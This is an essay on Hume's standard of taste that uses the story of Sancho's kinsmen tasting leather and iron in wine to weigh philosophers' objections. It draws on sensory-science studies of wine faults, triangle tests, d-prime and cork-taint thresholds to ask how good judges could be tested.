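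People can agree that a wine smells of leather and disagree about whether that is a fault, as they do with wines affected by the yeast *Brettanomyces*. GuildSomm's *Brettanomyces*, an article from a sommeliers' guild, lists leather among the yeast's common descriptors and calls the yeast perhaps the most polarizing "flaw". A writer in WineMaker's *Brettanomyces*, an article from a magazine for home winemakers, admits to a fondness for the wines of Châteauneuf-du-Pape, which are known for their barnyard smell. *Influence of Brettanomyces ethylphenols on red wine aroma evaluated by consumers* (Schumaker, Chandra and colleagues, 2017) notes that the yeast may add complexity at low concentrations and make a wine objectionable at high ones. Whether the flavour is a fault also depends on the drink. The review *Physiology, ecology and industrial applications of aroma formation in yeast* reports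 that the same family of phenolic flavours is desirable in lambic, wheat beer and a few other beer styles, which it helps to define, but counts as an off-flavour in most other fermented drinks.

Even so, perhaps few drinkers like a leathery flavour. The Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI) reports testing this by giving 104 red wine drinkers in Sydney clean wine and wine spiked with the yeast's compounds at various strengths. They liked the clean wine best and every spiked version significantly less, and the stronger the medicinal or leathery flavour, the lower the score. This is good evidence that leather is usually a fault at those strengths, but weaker evidence about a slight taste of leather like the one the kinsman noticed. The weakest spike contained 600 micrograms of 4-ethylphenol per litre, well above the institute's own threshold for Australian Cabernet, so the study did not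 test the faint traces that are supposed to add complexity. The average scores also don't rule out a minority who enjoyed the leather.

The researchers had to rely on people's enjoyment because analysing the contents of the glasses would have shown only how much of each compound was there. Anyone testing a claim that something is a fault must do the same, which raises the question of whose enjoyment should count.

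### Why a contented drinker should care

One of the mockers might accept that the kinsmen have better palates than he does, that the leather is really there, and that it bothers people who can taste it. He might still not care, because he can't taste it and he likes the wine. Jerrold Levinson raised the same problem about art in a 2002 article, and in its title he called it "the real problem" with Hume's standard of taste. He asked why someone who is not an ideal critic should care what ideal critics prefer. Telling that person that the critics have more delicate taste doesn't answer the question, since he can agree and still ask what he would gain by giving up the things he enjoys for the things they enjoy.

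Levinson answers that the contented reader would probably gain better experiences. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, sets out the view behind this answer. On this view, a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Ideal critics are people whose sensibilities allow them to appreciate masterpieces fully, and masterpieces are works that have stood the test of time. The *Iliad* has pleased readers in very different societies for well over two thousand years, so there is probably a great deal in it to enjoy. Someone who can enjoy all of it is therefore a promising guide to other works that offer as much, including some that the contented reader has never heard of or has given up on.

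*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an essay that builds on Levinson, argues that we want a standard so that we can predict which works will give us the most pleasure. This makes it easier to test whether a critic deserves a reader's trust, because the reader can keep count of how often he has enjoyed what the critic recommended. The key provides no such record, because finding it doesn't show anyone whether following the kinsmen's advice would make him happier with his wine.

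Levinson's answer is more convincing for Milton than for the leather. A reader gains something by learning to enjoy *Paradise Lost*, but a drinker who learns to taste the leather in a wine he already liked has lost something, at least with that wine. He could bring this loss on himself, since AWRI says that people detect the yeast's aroma more easily after repeated exposure. In *Influence of wine composition on consumer perception and acceptance of Brettanomyces metabolites* (Schumaker, Diako and colleagues, 2019), consumers with experience in the wine industry liked wines affected by the yeast's compounds less than those without it did. The experienced consumers may still get more out of clean wine than other people do, as Levinson's answer would require, so the result does not show that experience made them less happy with wine in general.

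The Sydney study gives the contented drinker a different reason to listen. Only 4% of the tasters had heard of *Brettanomyces*, and most of them probably could not have described the flavour that was putting them off. So a man who cannot pick out the leather may still be enjoying his wine less because of it, and a kinsman who can identify it could direct him to a better cask. This reason applies only if the leather has already reduced the man's pleasure.

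Riggle objects that even a real gain in access to beauty may not be worth what a person loses by it. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic named Oscar tells Oliver that if he perfects his sensibility, he will have access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted, but he is afraid of losing his connection to the works he loves, as a person who moves away may lose his friends. Riggle is concerned about these attachments, and about the way finding one thing beautiful can make a person less eager to look for others. He quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home and did not envy the Italians their skies. Levinson had raised a related worry, that people who all acquired ideal taste would share the same preferences and lose their individuality. Riggle doesn't share it, because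 if someone with tastes identical to yours has just taken up Schubert, that is no reason for you to choose Brahms.

Levinson could answer that Oliver can learn to enjoy Mozart and still enjoy Radiohead. Often this would be possible, and then Riggle's objection shows only that we have no duty to improve our taste in every direction at once. But some attachments would not survive. A woman who is fond of the leathery red wine her grandfather made might take a course in wine faults and afterwards taste mainly the fault. She would have a finer palate but no longer love the wine, and it is not obvious that she should want that change.

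She would also have to decide before she knew what it was like. Kieran (2008) argues in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal* that we probably can't reliably find out how an idealized version of ourselves would respond to a given work, because refining our taste changes our aesthetic character, and our character and personal history affect what we appreciate. Levinson's answer depends on this kind of forecast. The woman can ask people who have taken the course whether they are glad they did, and if most of them are, that is some reason to enrol. But none of them had her grandfather, so their responses may not predict hers.

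## General rules as the critic's key, and the charge of circularity

The key showed there was leather in the wine, but a critic also has to show that something in a poem makes it worse. Hume thinks critics can do this with rules, and he compares producing "general rules or avowed patterns of composition" to finding the key with the leather thong.

Hume bases the rules of art on experience of what has pleased people "in all countries and in all ages", not on reasoning from the idea of poetry. Much of what pleases in poetry, such as metaphor and exaggeration, is strictly false, and a poet who cut it all for exactness would write something insipid. The essay does not plainly state any rule, but Windsor finds one in Hume's moral philosophy. Painters and sculptors must balance their figures, because a figure that looks about to topple gives the viewer disagreeable ideas of falling and pain. According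 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Costelloe draws three more rules from Hume's remarks on poetry. Poets should depict what is familiar or at least plausible, keep their imaginative associations coherent, and prefer simplicity to excessive ornament.

### Silencing a bad critic

Hume imagines a bad critic who insists on his own feeling and refuses to submit to his opponent. To silence him, the opponent needs an avowed rule, a general principle they both already accept.

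*The Weeper*, by the seventeenth-century English poet Richard Crashaw, is about Mary Magdalene's tears. As she follows Christ around Galilee, her eyes become "two walking baths" and "portable, and compendious oceans". Suppose a man finds the poem deeply sad and sees nothing wrong with these lines, while a woman finds them ridiculous. She starts with a narrow version of the rule about ornament, that far-fetched comparisons weaken a passage meant to make us share someone's sorrow, and he agrees.

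Next she shows him the rule at work in examples he can feel. In *King Lear*, the old king holds his dead daughter and says "never" five times, and this plain word moves the man as much as it moves her. Hume wants some examples that show the quality by itself and in a high degree, so she also asks him to imagine a widower at a graveside who compares his eyes to a pair of leaking buckets, and the man winces at the comparison.

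Then she has to prove that the rule applies to Crashaw. She asks the man to picture a bath that walks and an ocean small enough to carry. These comparisons are far-fetched and come in a passage about sorrow, but they had not lessened his pity when he read them. Hume thinks the man must now conclude that "the fault lies in himself" and that he lacks delicacy.

The difficulty here differs from the one in the wine story, where nobody could see the leather until someone emptied the cask. Crashaw's baths are in print and anyone can point to them, but the man denied that they do any harm, and the key could not have settled a dispute about whether something is a fault. The woman settles it, if she does, by appealing to his own feelings, since he winced at the buckets before he knew that she would use this against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that rules help to separate true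 critics from pretenders in just this way, by letting us point out inconsistencies in how a critic responds.

But an inconsistency doesn't show which response was the mistake. The man may have been too dull to feel what is wrong with the baths, or too hard on the widower. Even if he was dull this once, that is little evidence about his taste in general. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London who disagree about which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is far too large, which the other had not noticed. Windsor thinks that after many such incidents the second visitor would do well to admit that his companion has the more delicate taste. They also can't judge much about the painting as a whole from the hand, since a rule applies to one feature at a time.

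### The crowd and the dissenter

In *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, MacLachlan notices that Hume's application of the story reverses it. Sancho's kinsmen were in a minority, and the discovery of the key proved them right against the people who laughed. The bad critic is also in a minority, but his opponent proves him wrong by showing that his judgment does not accord with the general judgment. MacLachlan adds that the word "avowed" hides a difficulty, because Hume does not explain how the principles of art come to be accepted, or by whom.

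The reversal is only partial. The general judgment behind a rule concerns many works over a long time, and it may differ from what most people think of the work in dispute. Suppose everyone in a town admired *The Weeper* except one woman. She could take each of her neighbours through *King Lear* and the leaking buckets, using general agreement about other works against their mistaken view of this one. Hume's procedure requires the bad critic himself to avow the rule and feel its effect in the examples, so she would not be asking her neighbours to defer to a majority.

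MacLachlan's point is much stronger when someone disagrees with the rule itself. The key could have proved everyone at the tasting wrong, experts included, because it did not depend on what any of them enjoyed. But a rule about what people enjoy can only be overturned by more facts about what people enjoy. Anyone who preferred Bunyan to Addison in 1757 was going against general opinion, at least as Hume saw it, and with no equivalent of the key to find, he could be vindicated only if later readers came to agree with him.

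### When the critic does not give way

Hume assumes that the bad critic will come to see what his opponent is pointing at, and Sverdlik asks what happens if he doesn't. Crashaw's baths are easy to point out, but suppose that two readers disagree about whether a narrator is being ironic, and rereading doesn't help. Sverdlik suspects that Hume would fall back on emptying the cask, although most disputes about art have no equivalent test. The readers could also look for a defect in one of them, such as a poor ear, or show the passage to many people and see whether they agree. If they asked only experts, and all the experts heard the irony, they would have a consensus answer, which people count as correct because chosen experts agree on it and not because of any independent fact.

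The critic can also see the quality and still give up the rule, like a drinker who decides that he enjoys a metallic taste. Hume seems to allow this when he says that if Ariosto's supposed faults turned out to please, critics would have to drop the rules that condemned them. But he means that they please readers in general, so one critic's liking for the phrase "walking baths" would not be enough to overturn a rule.

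The man could make a better case by looking for exceptions to the woman's rule. In Shakespeare's *Richard II*, the king suggests that he and his weeping cousin let their tears fall on one spot until they dig a pair of graves. This is about as far-fetched as anything in Crashaw, and many playgoers find it moving. The woman might amend her rule to allow far-fetched comparisons from a character who is playing with his own grief. The man could then ask for another exception, because *The Weeper* is a devotional poem and its first readers may have wanted it to astonish them as well as sadden them. Hume gives him some support, and on Hume's view the woman might be the prejudiced critic. Hume says that critics must judge a work by the end it was made for and put themselves in the place of its intended audience, instead of condemning it by the manners of their own age.

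On Sverdlik's reading, Immanuel Kant would deny that the rule ever bound the man. Kant says in the *Critique of Judgment* that no rule can compel anyone to recognize a thing as beautiful, because with a dress, a house or a flower we want to look "with our own eyes". If so, a rule of taste only sums up past experience, and someone who accepts it does not contradict himself when a new work affects him differently. Sverdlik treats the twentieth-century philosopher Arnold Isenberg as a follower of Kant on this point. Isenberg discusses a critic who praises the wavelike contour of four figures in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. The critic can't mean that wavelike contours improve every painting. Isenberg reads the remark as a "direction for perceiving" this painting, with no implications for any other.

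A defender of Hume can reply that Isenberg has left out the reasoning. Someone might follow the critic's direction, see the wavelike contour, and still think the painting poor. The contour alone doesn't imply anything about the painting's merit, just as comparing eyes to baths doesn't by itself make Crashaw's poem good or bad. The verdict looks like an arbitrary preference unless the critic adds a premise that such a quality makes a work better or worse. That premise is a rule, and adding it makes the argument valid.

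Sverdlik offers the Kantian the answer that not every reason is a premise in an argument. A man who sees his wife in front of him in daylight has a reason to believe she is there without inferring it from anything. The Humean can accept this and reply that seeing something may justify a description of it, but that it is harder to understand how seeing alone could justify praise. Sverdlik calls this an impasse and does not try to resolve it. He thinks the Kantian is right that no sane person would promise to like an unseen painting because it had wavelike contours, and that the Humean is right to wonder how anyone moves from seeing the contours to judging the painting beautiful.

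Hume's view of sentiment may help a little with this impasse. For Hume, finding the baths ridiculous is a feeling, and people do not deduce feelings. Once someone has drawn the man's attention to the lines, he may simply feel that they are absurd, and he needs no further premise, just as he needs none to laugh at a joke. Isenberg describes this kind of persuasion well, and it is probably how most criticism works. The missing premise matters when the man has looked hard at the lines, still feels nothing wrong, and is told that he ought to. He can then fairly ask why, and telling him to look again does not answer his question.

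But to silence him, the rule would have to hold without exception, and it is hard to believe that any rule of taste does. Its defenders can add exceptions, restrict it to extreme cases, or say with the American philosopher Monroe Beardsley that it describes only what tends to be good or bad. Sverdlik says that to a Kantian these are useless "epicycles", like the extra circles astronomers once added to save a failing theory. A tendency is easier to believe than a strict rule, but it proves less, because the man can agree that far-fetched comparisons usually weaken sorrow and still consistently deny that they do so in *The Weeper*. Windsor accepts this and says that Hume's "must" is too strong. Distorted proportions may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one, so the rule gives only a reason that other facts about the work can defeat. A critic can therefore use rules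 to build a good case against an opponent, but not to force him to admit he is wrong.

### Why not simply ask the critics?

Sverdlik doubts that asking a panel of true judges would end many arguments. An amateur who disagrees with a specialist about a Chinese vase can grant that she knows far more about Chinese pottery and still suspect that this vase is one of her blind spots.

Shelley explains why Hume compares the key with rules rather than with the joint verdict of true judges. Hume allows that some differences of taste are blameless. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard shows that he was wrong at any of those ages. Suppose that five true judges condemn *The Weeper*. Its admirer can answer that this may be a blameless difference, and that a single true judge on his side would prove it. More judges would lengthen the odds against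 him, but only the verdict of every true judge, including the dead, the unborn and the merely possible, would rule him out. Shelley thinks that the admirer can't answer a rule in this way. A rule is also more useful because people can apply it to any poem with far-fetched comparisons, while a verdict on *The Weeper* settles only the dispute about that poem.

Shelley is right that a rule can be used again, but it is less clear that a rule is more conclusive than a verdict. Hume's rules are observations about what has pleased everywhere and always, so the admirer could still hope to find a country or a century in which people love "walking baths", much as he could hope to find one dissenting judge. If he finds the rule harder to reject than the verdict, this is because he has accepted the rule himself and felt its effect in other cases.

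Shelley also points out that Hume describes the true judge in detail but only outlines how to find the rules and never carries out the work. Shelley concludes that Hume preferred the rules but had more confidence in the judges. Windsor says it must be the other way round, because we need rules to find out who has delicate taste and so can't be more confident in the judges than in the rules.

### The circle

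If people must know which works are good before they can identify the judges, but need the judges to tell them which works are good, they can't do either. Kivy made this charge in a 1967 article, reprinted in Babich (2019), *Reading David Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste"*. In his version, good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those who have the five qualities, and critics who have the five qualities are those who approve good works of art.

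With this circular reasoning, a club of readers who all think Ogilby a better poet than Milton could claim that Ogilby is great because good critics admire him, and that they are good critics because they admire Ogilby. Milton's admirers could say the same about Milton. Each group would pass its own test, so the tests would not help an outsider decide which group to trust.

Wieand replies, as Windsor reports, that the circle concerns only how we identify true judges. There could still be true judges whose verdicts make some things beautiful, even if nobody had a good way of picking them out, just as someone in a village has the sharpest eyes even if the village has no eye chart. This is a fair point about logic, but Wieand acknowledges that the standard would then be useless in practice. Windsor adds that we would also have no reason to believe a standard existed. This is a serious problem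 for Hume, who holds that an idea means something only if we can trace it to experience.

James Noxon, another commentator whom Windsor discusses, accepts the circle but thinks it is harmless because it describes what happened. Great works survived because people who cared about art admired and protected them, and connoisseurs earned their standing by appreciating those same works. This history is plausible, but it doesn't show that some tastes are better than others, as Hume wants to do, because the Ogilby club could give an equally accurate history of itself.

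Windsor's own answer to the charge of circularity is to begin with works that people have admired for centuries. Hume says that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London, despite every change of climate, government, religion and language. Authority or prejudice may make a bad poet popular for a time, but posterity and foreigners will see his faults. Critics can study the works that have lasted, draw rules from them about what pleases and displeases, and use the rules to find out who has delicate taste, all without already knowing who the true judges are.

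Windsor explains why the rules are needed as well as the old masterpieces. A tester who simply asked people whether they admired Homer would learn very little, since everyone knows that they are supposed to. In the story, too, everybody agreed that the wine was good, and the kinsmen stood out by naming something wrong with it. In the same way, nobody doubts that *The Supper at Emmaus* is a great painting, and a visitor shows his delicacy by noticing the hand. A rule of perspective then confirms that the hand is a blemish. (Someone could still object that the huge hand is what makes the disciple's gesture so startling, and the rule would not answer him.)

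### Old reputations compared with the key

The key provided an answer that didn't depend on the judges' opinions and stayed hidden until they had reported. A work's reputation over the centuries has these features only in part.

The evidence doesn't depend on any critic alive today. Homer was famous long before any of his current readers were born, so critics who prefer Ogilby can't change the evidence by agreeing with one another. This is enough to answer the logical charge, and Windsor is right that Hume's argument need not be circular.

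But critics help to form the opinions that make up a reputation. Hume says that men of delicate taste make their approval prevail, and that every convert to a real poet makes further converts. Shelley infers that true judges must approve a work before it wins universal approval. If he is right, the rules come from works that true judges picked out. Windsor answers that it doesn't matter who first praises a work, as long as the praise becomes general and lasts. Caravaggio's reputation collapsed in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth, and historians usually credit the recovery to one critic, Roberto Longhi. For Windsor, Longhi's role is no different from that of someone who points out a fine stroke that other people then enjoy for themselves.

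That seems a good answer if the other people really do enjoy it for themselves. But the audiences Hume treats as independent often knew what the others had admired. Readers in eighteenth-century Paris admired Homer partly because their schoolmasters told them that the Romans had. Lasting admiration also depends on whether a work was copied. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, but only seven survive complete.

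Old reputations also change more than Hume expected. He contrasts philosophers, who replace one another in turn, with Terence and Virgil, who keep an "undisputed empire" over men's minds. Yet Plato, one of the philosophers he names, surely has far more readers today than Terence. Windsor suggests that a few more centuries might settle doubtful cases, such as whether Caravaggio keeps his place, but someone testing judges can't wait that long.

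Only people's pleasure could support a claim that a work has a fault, so using it as evidence is no objection. The record of which works have lasted is like the Sydney wine study on a much larger scale, but without controls. It can support a rule about what usually pleases, which the key could not. But the record, unlike the key, was never hidden, so a pretender can look up which poets he ought to admire. A tester would learn more by giving him an unfamiliar poem in which the rule predicts a fault.

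### Which of the five marks can be checked

Hume admits that the questions of where to find true judges and how to distinguish them from pretenders are embarrassing, but he insists that they are "questions of fact, not of sentiment". People may disagree about whether a man has good sense or is free from prejudice, but they can argue about it as they would about any other fact, by producing the best evidence they have.

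Kivy and Windsor agree that good sense can be checked without mentioning art. A tester could give someone an argument with a hidden mistake and see whether he finds it. It is less certain that someone who passes would also judge poems well. Good sense in Hume's critic is the ability to keep all the parts of a work in mind, compare them, and judge how well they serve its purpose. Hume thinks that a man of sense with experience in an art almost never fails to judge its beauty, but he offers no evidence. An accountant who is brilliant at comparing the parts of a ledger might still be unable to do the same with an epic.

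Kivy makes a similar case for freedom from prejudice, since someone who can be impartial in moral matters can presumably be impartial about a poem. But prejudice is often local, and a magistrate who is scrupulously fair in court may still overrate his friend's poems. A tester could check for prejudice more directly by giving him a poem under his friend's name and, some months later, the same poem under a stranger's. If his opinion changes with the name, he is probably prejudiced, and the tester doesn't have to know whether the poem is any good. The method would miss prejudices that have nothing to do with names, such as a distaste for the style of devotional poetry Crashaw wrote.

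Kivy thinks that practice and comparison are the two marks of a good critic that do make Hume's account circular. Hume speaks of practice with a "species of beauty" and of comparing degrees of excellence, so it seems that we must recognize beauty before we can say who has practised. Windsor replies that Hume uses these words for artistic merit of any degree, since he finds some harmony even in vulgar ballads. A critic who had read only masterpieces would also struggle to judge how bad a poem was. On this reading, practice and comparison require only that the critic has met enough works of enough different kinds, which a few questions about his reading could establish. However, Windsor follows Peter Jones in calling them procedures for improving taste, not traits of the critic. A list of what a critic has read does not show how well he judges.

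A tester can check other marks of a good judge, but delicacy is the only one he can test by hiding an answer in the thing the judge is tasting or reading, for instance by adding iron to a glass of wine. Delicacy also includes feeling the right pleasure or displeasure, and to test that he would still need a rule, with the uncertainty that rules bring.

Knowing that a person has one of these marks is also different from knowing that the mark makes him a better critic. Kivy complained that "good sense" both describes people and approves of them, so that Hume had only pushed the value judgment a step back. Windsor thinks we can measure good sense without approving of it, but he sees a deeper problem, which he credits to Nick Zangwill. How could we know that these are the right qualities for a critic unless we already knew what makes one judgment of art better than another?

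Hume answers that all mankind agrees in valuing such a character. Windsor doubts that this holds for every art, since some dance music may be best appreciated by people too drunk to have much good sense. Víctor Durà-Vilà has argued that a true judge sometimes also needs courage, to champion works against the prejudices of the day. Windsor therefore suggests that there may be several "worlds" of taste, each with its own marks of a good critic. He also mentions Clement Greenberg, a renowned critic of painting who avoided practising with a picture before he reached his verdict. How long Greenberg looked is a question of fact, but it is much harder to settle whether he would have judged better by looking longer. A tester would have to compare his verdicts with some record of which paintings were good, and the best record Hume can offer is their reputation a few centuries later.

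## Testing real wine tasters with hidden answers

With only one cask to go on, Hume's bystander could not rule out a lucky guess. Sensory scientists, who study taste and smell by experiment, account for luck by running many trials and calculating beforehand how many a guesser would get right.

### The odd glass out

One of their standard methods is the triangle test. The taster gets three glasses. Two hold the same wine, and the third differs in a way that only the tester knows. He has to pick the odd one out, guessing if he can't tell, so someone who notices nothing will still be right one time in three.

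In 30 trials, a guesser should get about 10 right, but he has a 9% chance of getting at least 14 and a 4% chance of getting at least 15. Researchers usually accept that a result is more than luck if a guesser would do as well less than 5% of the time, so a taster needs at least 15 to pass. A taster who notices the difference in one trial out of five, and guesses in the rest, will average 14 and fail more often than he passes. Failing the test is therefore much weaker evidence about a taster's ability than passing it.

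The tester also has to keep other clues from the tasters. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains*, a study of yeasts, the researchers labelled each glass with a random three-digit number and balanced the position of the odd glass, so that nobody could gain by habitually choosing the middle one. They first tried the method on two wines, one made with a wine yeast and the other with a laboratory yeast. Sixty-five people each did this triangle test six times, and they picked the odd glass in 42% of the 390 trials. Guessing alone would almost never produce that many right answers, but the tasters did only about as well as people who notice the difference 13% of the time and otherwise guess.

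That result is mainly about the wines, since it shows that some people can sometimes tell them apart. To learn about one taster, the tester has to give him a series of trials. *Aromatypicity of Austrian Pinot Blanc Wines* describes choosing judges this way. Trainees took 12 triangle tests with citrus or pear odours in wine and had to get at least eight right. Someone guessing would do that only about 2% of the time. Of the 38 people who attended the training, 12 passed it. Hume said that finding good judges was a question of fact, and these tests answer at least part of that question, though only for citrus and pear.

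Sancho's kinsmen said what they tasted in the wine, but a taster in a triangle test only has to pick out the odd glass. The test therefore measures how fine his palate is but reveals little about how exact it is.

### Casks without a key

The taster in a triangle test knows that one glass is different, but the kinsmen had only one cask and didn't know whether anything was wrong with it. To find out whether someone can do what they did, a tester needs clean casks as well as tainted ones, because a taster who reports leather every time will be right about every tainted cask.

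Suppose a tester hangs a leather thong in 25 casks, leaves another 25 clean, and serves wine from all 50 in random order. The first taster reports leather in 20 of the tainted casks and 5 of the clean ones. The second reports it in 24 of the tainted casks and 20 of the clean ones. A correct report of leather is a hit, and a report of leather in a clean cask is a false alarm. The second taster has more hits, so he would have seemed the better taster if the test had used only tainted casks.

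Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z gives the point on the bell curve that has a given proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Half the area lies below the average, so z(0.5) is 0; z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The first taster's hit rate is 20 in 25, or 0.8, and his false-alarm rate is 0.2, so his d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. The second taster's hit and false-alarm rates are 0.96 and 0.8, which give a d′ of 1.75 − 0.84, or about 0.91.

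Even a clean wine sometimes seems slightly leathery, so each taster has to decide how leathery a wine must seem before he complains. The statistic d′ estimates how much more leathery the tainted wines seem to him on average, in standard deviations, assuming that his impressions of both sorts of wine vary equally and follow a bell curve. The first taster complains only when a wine seems clearly more leathery than clean wine usually does. The second complains unless a wine seems unusually clean. If the second complained less readily, he would have fewer false alarms and fewer hits, but his d′ would stay about the same because his palate would not have changed. A man who reported leather in 24 casks of each kind would have a d′ of zero, however sure he sounded. The discovery of the key was such uncertain evidence because a taster might have complained about any wine, but habitual complaining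 does not raise d′.

Even 50 casks are too few to rank these two men reliably. The difference between their scores is 0.77, and its standard error (roughly, the amount by which luck would typically shift it) is about 0.67. With 250 casks and the same rates, the difference would be well beyond what luck is likely to produce, but few tasters could judge that many in one day.

### A known dose of taint

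The closest modern counterpart of the key in Hume's story is something the tester adds to the wine, usually a measured dose of a chemical that spoils it. A common choice is 2,4,6-trichloroanisole (TCA), the main compound behind cork taint, which makes wine smell of mould or damp cardboard. The tester knows which glass contains the TCA and how much, and has the same wine without it for comparison.

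Prescott, Norris and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating a "consumer rejection threshold" for cork taint in white wine*, used a New Zealand Chardonnay, chosen partly because it had a screw cap. Their 58 tasters drank white wine regularly, and the researchers did not mention cork taint to them. In the first session, the tasters compared pairs of glasses, one clean and one with added TCA, and said which they preferred. The dose increased from pair to pair, up to 32 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre. At least a week later, the same people took triangle tests with doses up to 4 nanograms per litre. Each series also included a set in which the "tainted" glass had received only the alcohol used to dissolve the TCA.

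The tasters as a group could pick out the tainted glass from about 2.1 nanograms of TCA per litre. At that strength, one gram would taint about 190 Olympic swimming pools. They began to prefer the clean wine at about 3.1 nanograms per litre. These figures depend partly on the size of the group. Prescott and colleagues set the detection threshold at the dose where 45% of answers were right, because 58 people need that share to beat chance. A larger group would have needed a smaller share, so its threshold would have been lower.

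The researchers measured both thresholds, so they tested a detection claim and a fault claim separately. People who could detect smaller doses also tended to reject smaller doses, but the correlation was only 0.34. In a second experiment with 30 new tasters, about 10% still chose the tainted glass at 32 nanograms. People with no preference would choose the tainted glass half the time by chance, so perhaps a fifth of the group either could not smell the taint or did not mind it. The researchers could not tell which, because they gave nobody a triangle test above 4 nanograms.

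Prescott and colleagues list earlier TCA thresholds ranging from 1.4 nanograms per litre in a Pinot noir to 210 in a Sauvignon blanc. The figure of 210 came from inexperienced tasters, and a more experienced panel in the same study detected TCA at 17.4. Most published thresholds lie between 3 and 10 nanograms per litre, according to the review *Uncorking Haloanisoles in Wine*, and they are lower in white wine than in red, where tannins and oak can hide the smell.

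Individuals differ more than these group averages suggest. *Testing the Sensitivity of Potential Panelists for Wine Taint Compounds* (McKay, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) cites personal thresholds for TCA from 1 to 250 nanograms per litre among experienced tasters and from 2.5 to 25,000 among inexperienced ones. *Individual Differences in Thresholds and Consumer Preferences for Rotundone* (Gaby, Bakke and colleagues, 2020) reports that some people with an otherwise normal sense of smell cannot detect rotundone, the compound that makes some Shiraz smell peppery, even at high concentrations. If one of Hume's mockers had a similar gap in his sense of smell, he could have tasted the wine as slowly and carefully as the kinsmen did and still found nothing.

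A machine can check a taster's report of cork taint, as the key and thong did for the tasters in Hume's story. *Thermal Desorption–Vocus Enables Online Nondestructive Quantification of 2,4,6-Trichloroanisole in Cork Stoppers* (Cappellin, Lopez-Hilfiker and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument that measures the TCA in a cork without damaging it, even when there is too little for anyone to smell. Cappellin and colleagues say that people can notice 1 to 2 nanograms per litre in a wine but not less than 0.5. A measurement of this kind can show whether there was enough in the wine for anyone to taste, which finding the thong did not.

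### Trained and untrained tasters

McKay and colleagues compared tasters with different amounts of practice, using five compounds that can spoil red wine, including TCA and the leathery-smelling 4-ethylphenol. They used charcoal to remove some of the aroma from a young Shiraz, then added each compound to a separate batch at its previously reported threshold. Thirty-four judges smelled the wines in black glasses without tasting them. Each judge did three triangle tests per compound, and at least two correct answers counted as detecting it.

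Twenty of the 34 judges detected the leathery compound. Experienced judges, who had served on wine panels for at least six months, detected an average of 3.69 of the five compounds, and the others detected 1.72. (The paper reports 18 experienced and 16 inexperienced judges, but these averages are arithmetically possible only if 16 were experienced and 18 inexperienced.) Someone guessing would get at least two of three triangles right, and so appear to detect a compound, about 26% of the time, for an average of 1.3 of the five compounds. The experienced judges clearly did much better than that, but the inexperienced judges did not.

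McKay and colleagues credit the difference to training and experience. Another possible explanation is that people with a poor sense of smell rarely join wine panels or soon leave them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same people before and after training and compare them with untrained people.

The two groups did equally well with TCA, which only 14 or 15 of the 34 judges detected. McKay and colleagues required 17 to count the result as better than chance. That threshold is right for 34 single triangle tests, in which a guesser succeeds a third of the time. But a guesser succeeds less often under their two-out-of-three rule, so 14 would have been enough. TCA also came last in the session, when the judges may have been tired.

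Judges who detected one compound were not reliably better at detecting another. The correlations between compounds ranged from −0.13 to 0.28, and none was statistically significant. Three trials per compound give only a rough measure of a judge's ability, so the researchers may have missed a connection. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion that one kinsman could be better at detecting leather and the other at detecting iron.

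*Assessing the influence of music on wine perception among wine professionals*, however, cites studies in which wine experts were no more sensitive than other people to odours, including those typical of wine. The 2025 review *How we learn to like* reports that the evidence for experts' superiority is stronger for telling odours apart or identifying them than for detecting faint ones. In one study it describes, experts noticed a lemon odour mixed into a clove odour at a concentration too low for non-experts to notice. Practice may therefore improve what Hume called exactness more than fineness. A professional may need as much TCA as anyone else to smell it in plain water, but be better at finding it among the other smells of a wine.

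Exactness also has limits. *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001) cites research on trained people who could recognize single odours almost perfectly but identify no more than three or four in a mixture.

### White wine dyed red

Morrot and colleagues are better known for their own experiment, in which the planted feature was a colour. Their tasters were 54 undergraduates studying oenology, the science of winemaking, at the University of Bordeaux. In the first session, each student listed words for the smells of a white and a red Bordeaux, and said which wine had more of each smell. The students typically used words such as honey, lychee and citrus for the white wine, and words such as blackcurrant, cherry and raspberry for the red.

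A week later, each student received the same list in alphabetical order and two more glasses, and again assigned each word to one of the glasses. Both now held the white wine, but the researchers had coloured one red with a dye made from grapes. The students generally gave the red-wine words to the dyed wine and the white-wine words to the other glass.

The 2026 paper *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise* points out that the tasters in this study were undergraduates. Nobody asked them whether either wine was white or red. The study therefore doesn't prove that wine experts can't tell white wine from red, though people often retell it that way. Morrot and colleagues say that in other tests, people who smelled a wine without seeing it identified its colour correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the students may have had some useful evidence from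 smell but relied on sight instead.

Morrot and colleagues call the result a true perceptual illusion, in which the colour changed what the students smelled. Their method can't quite establish this, because a student who smelled no cherry in either glass still had to assign the word to one of them, and the one that looked like red wine was the sensible guess. Letting the students answer "neither" would have better shown how many false alarms the dye caused and how many answers were only guesses.

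The dye may also have had a faint smell. To check, Morrot and colleagues gave 50 other people six triangle tests each, with dyed and undyed wine in opaque glasses under red light. The tasters were right in 120 of 300 trials, which the researchers treated as no better than chance. But someone guessing would get about 100 right, and would get 120 or more only about once in a hundred such experiments. The 40% success rate is also close to the 42% that the yeast researchers took as proof of a real difference. Still, it is hard to see why a faint smell would make a white wine remind people of blackcurrants.

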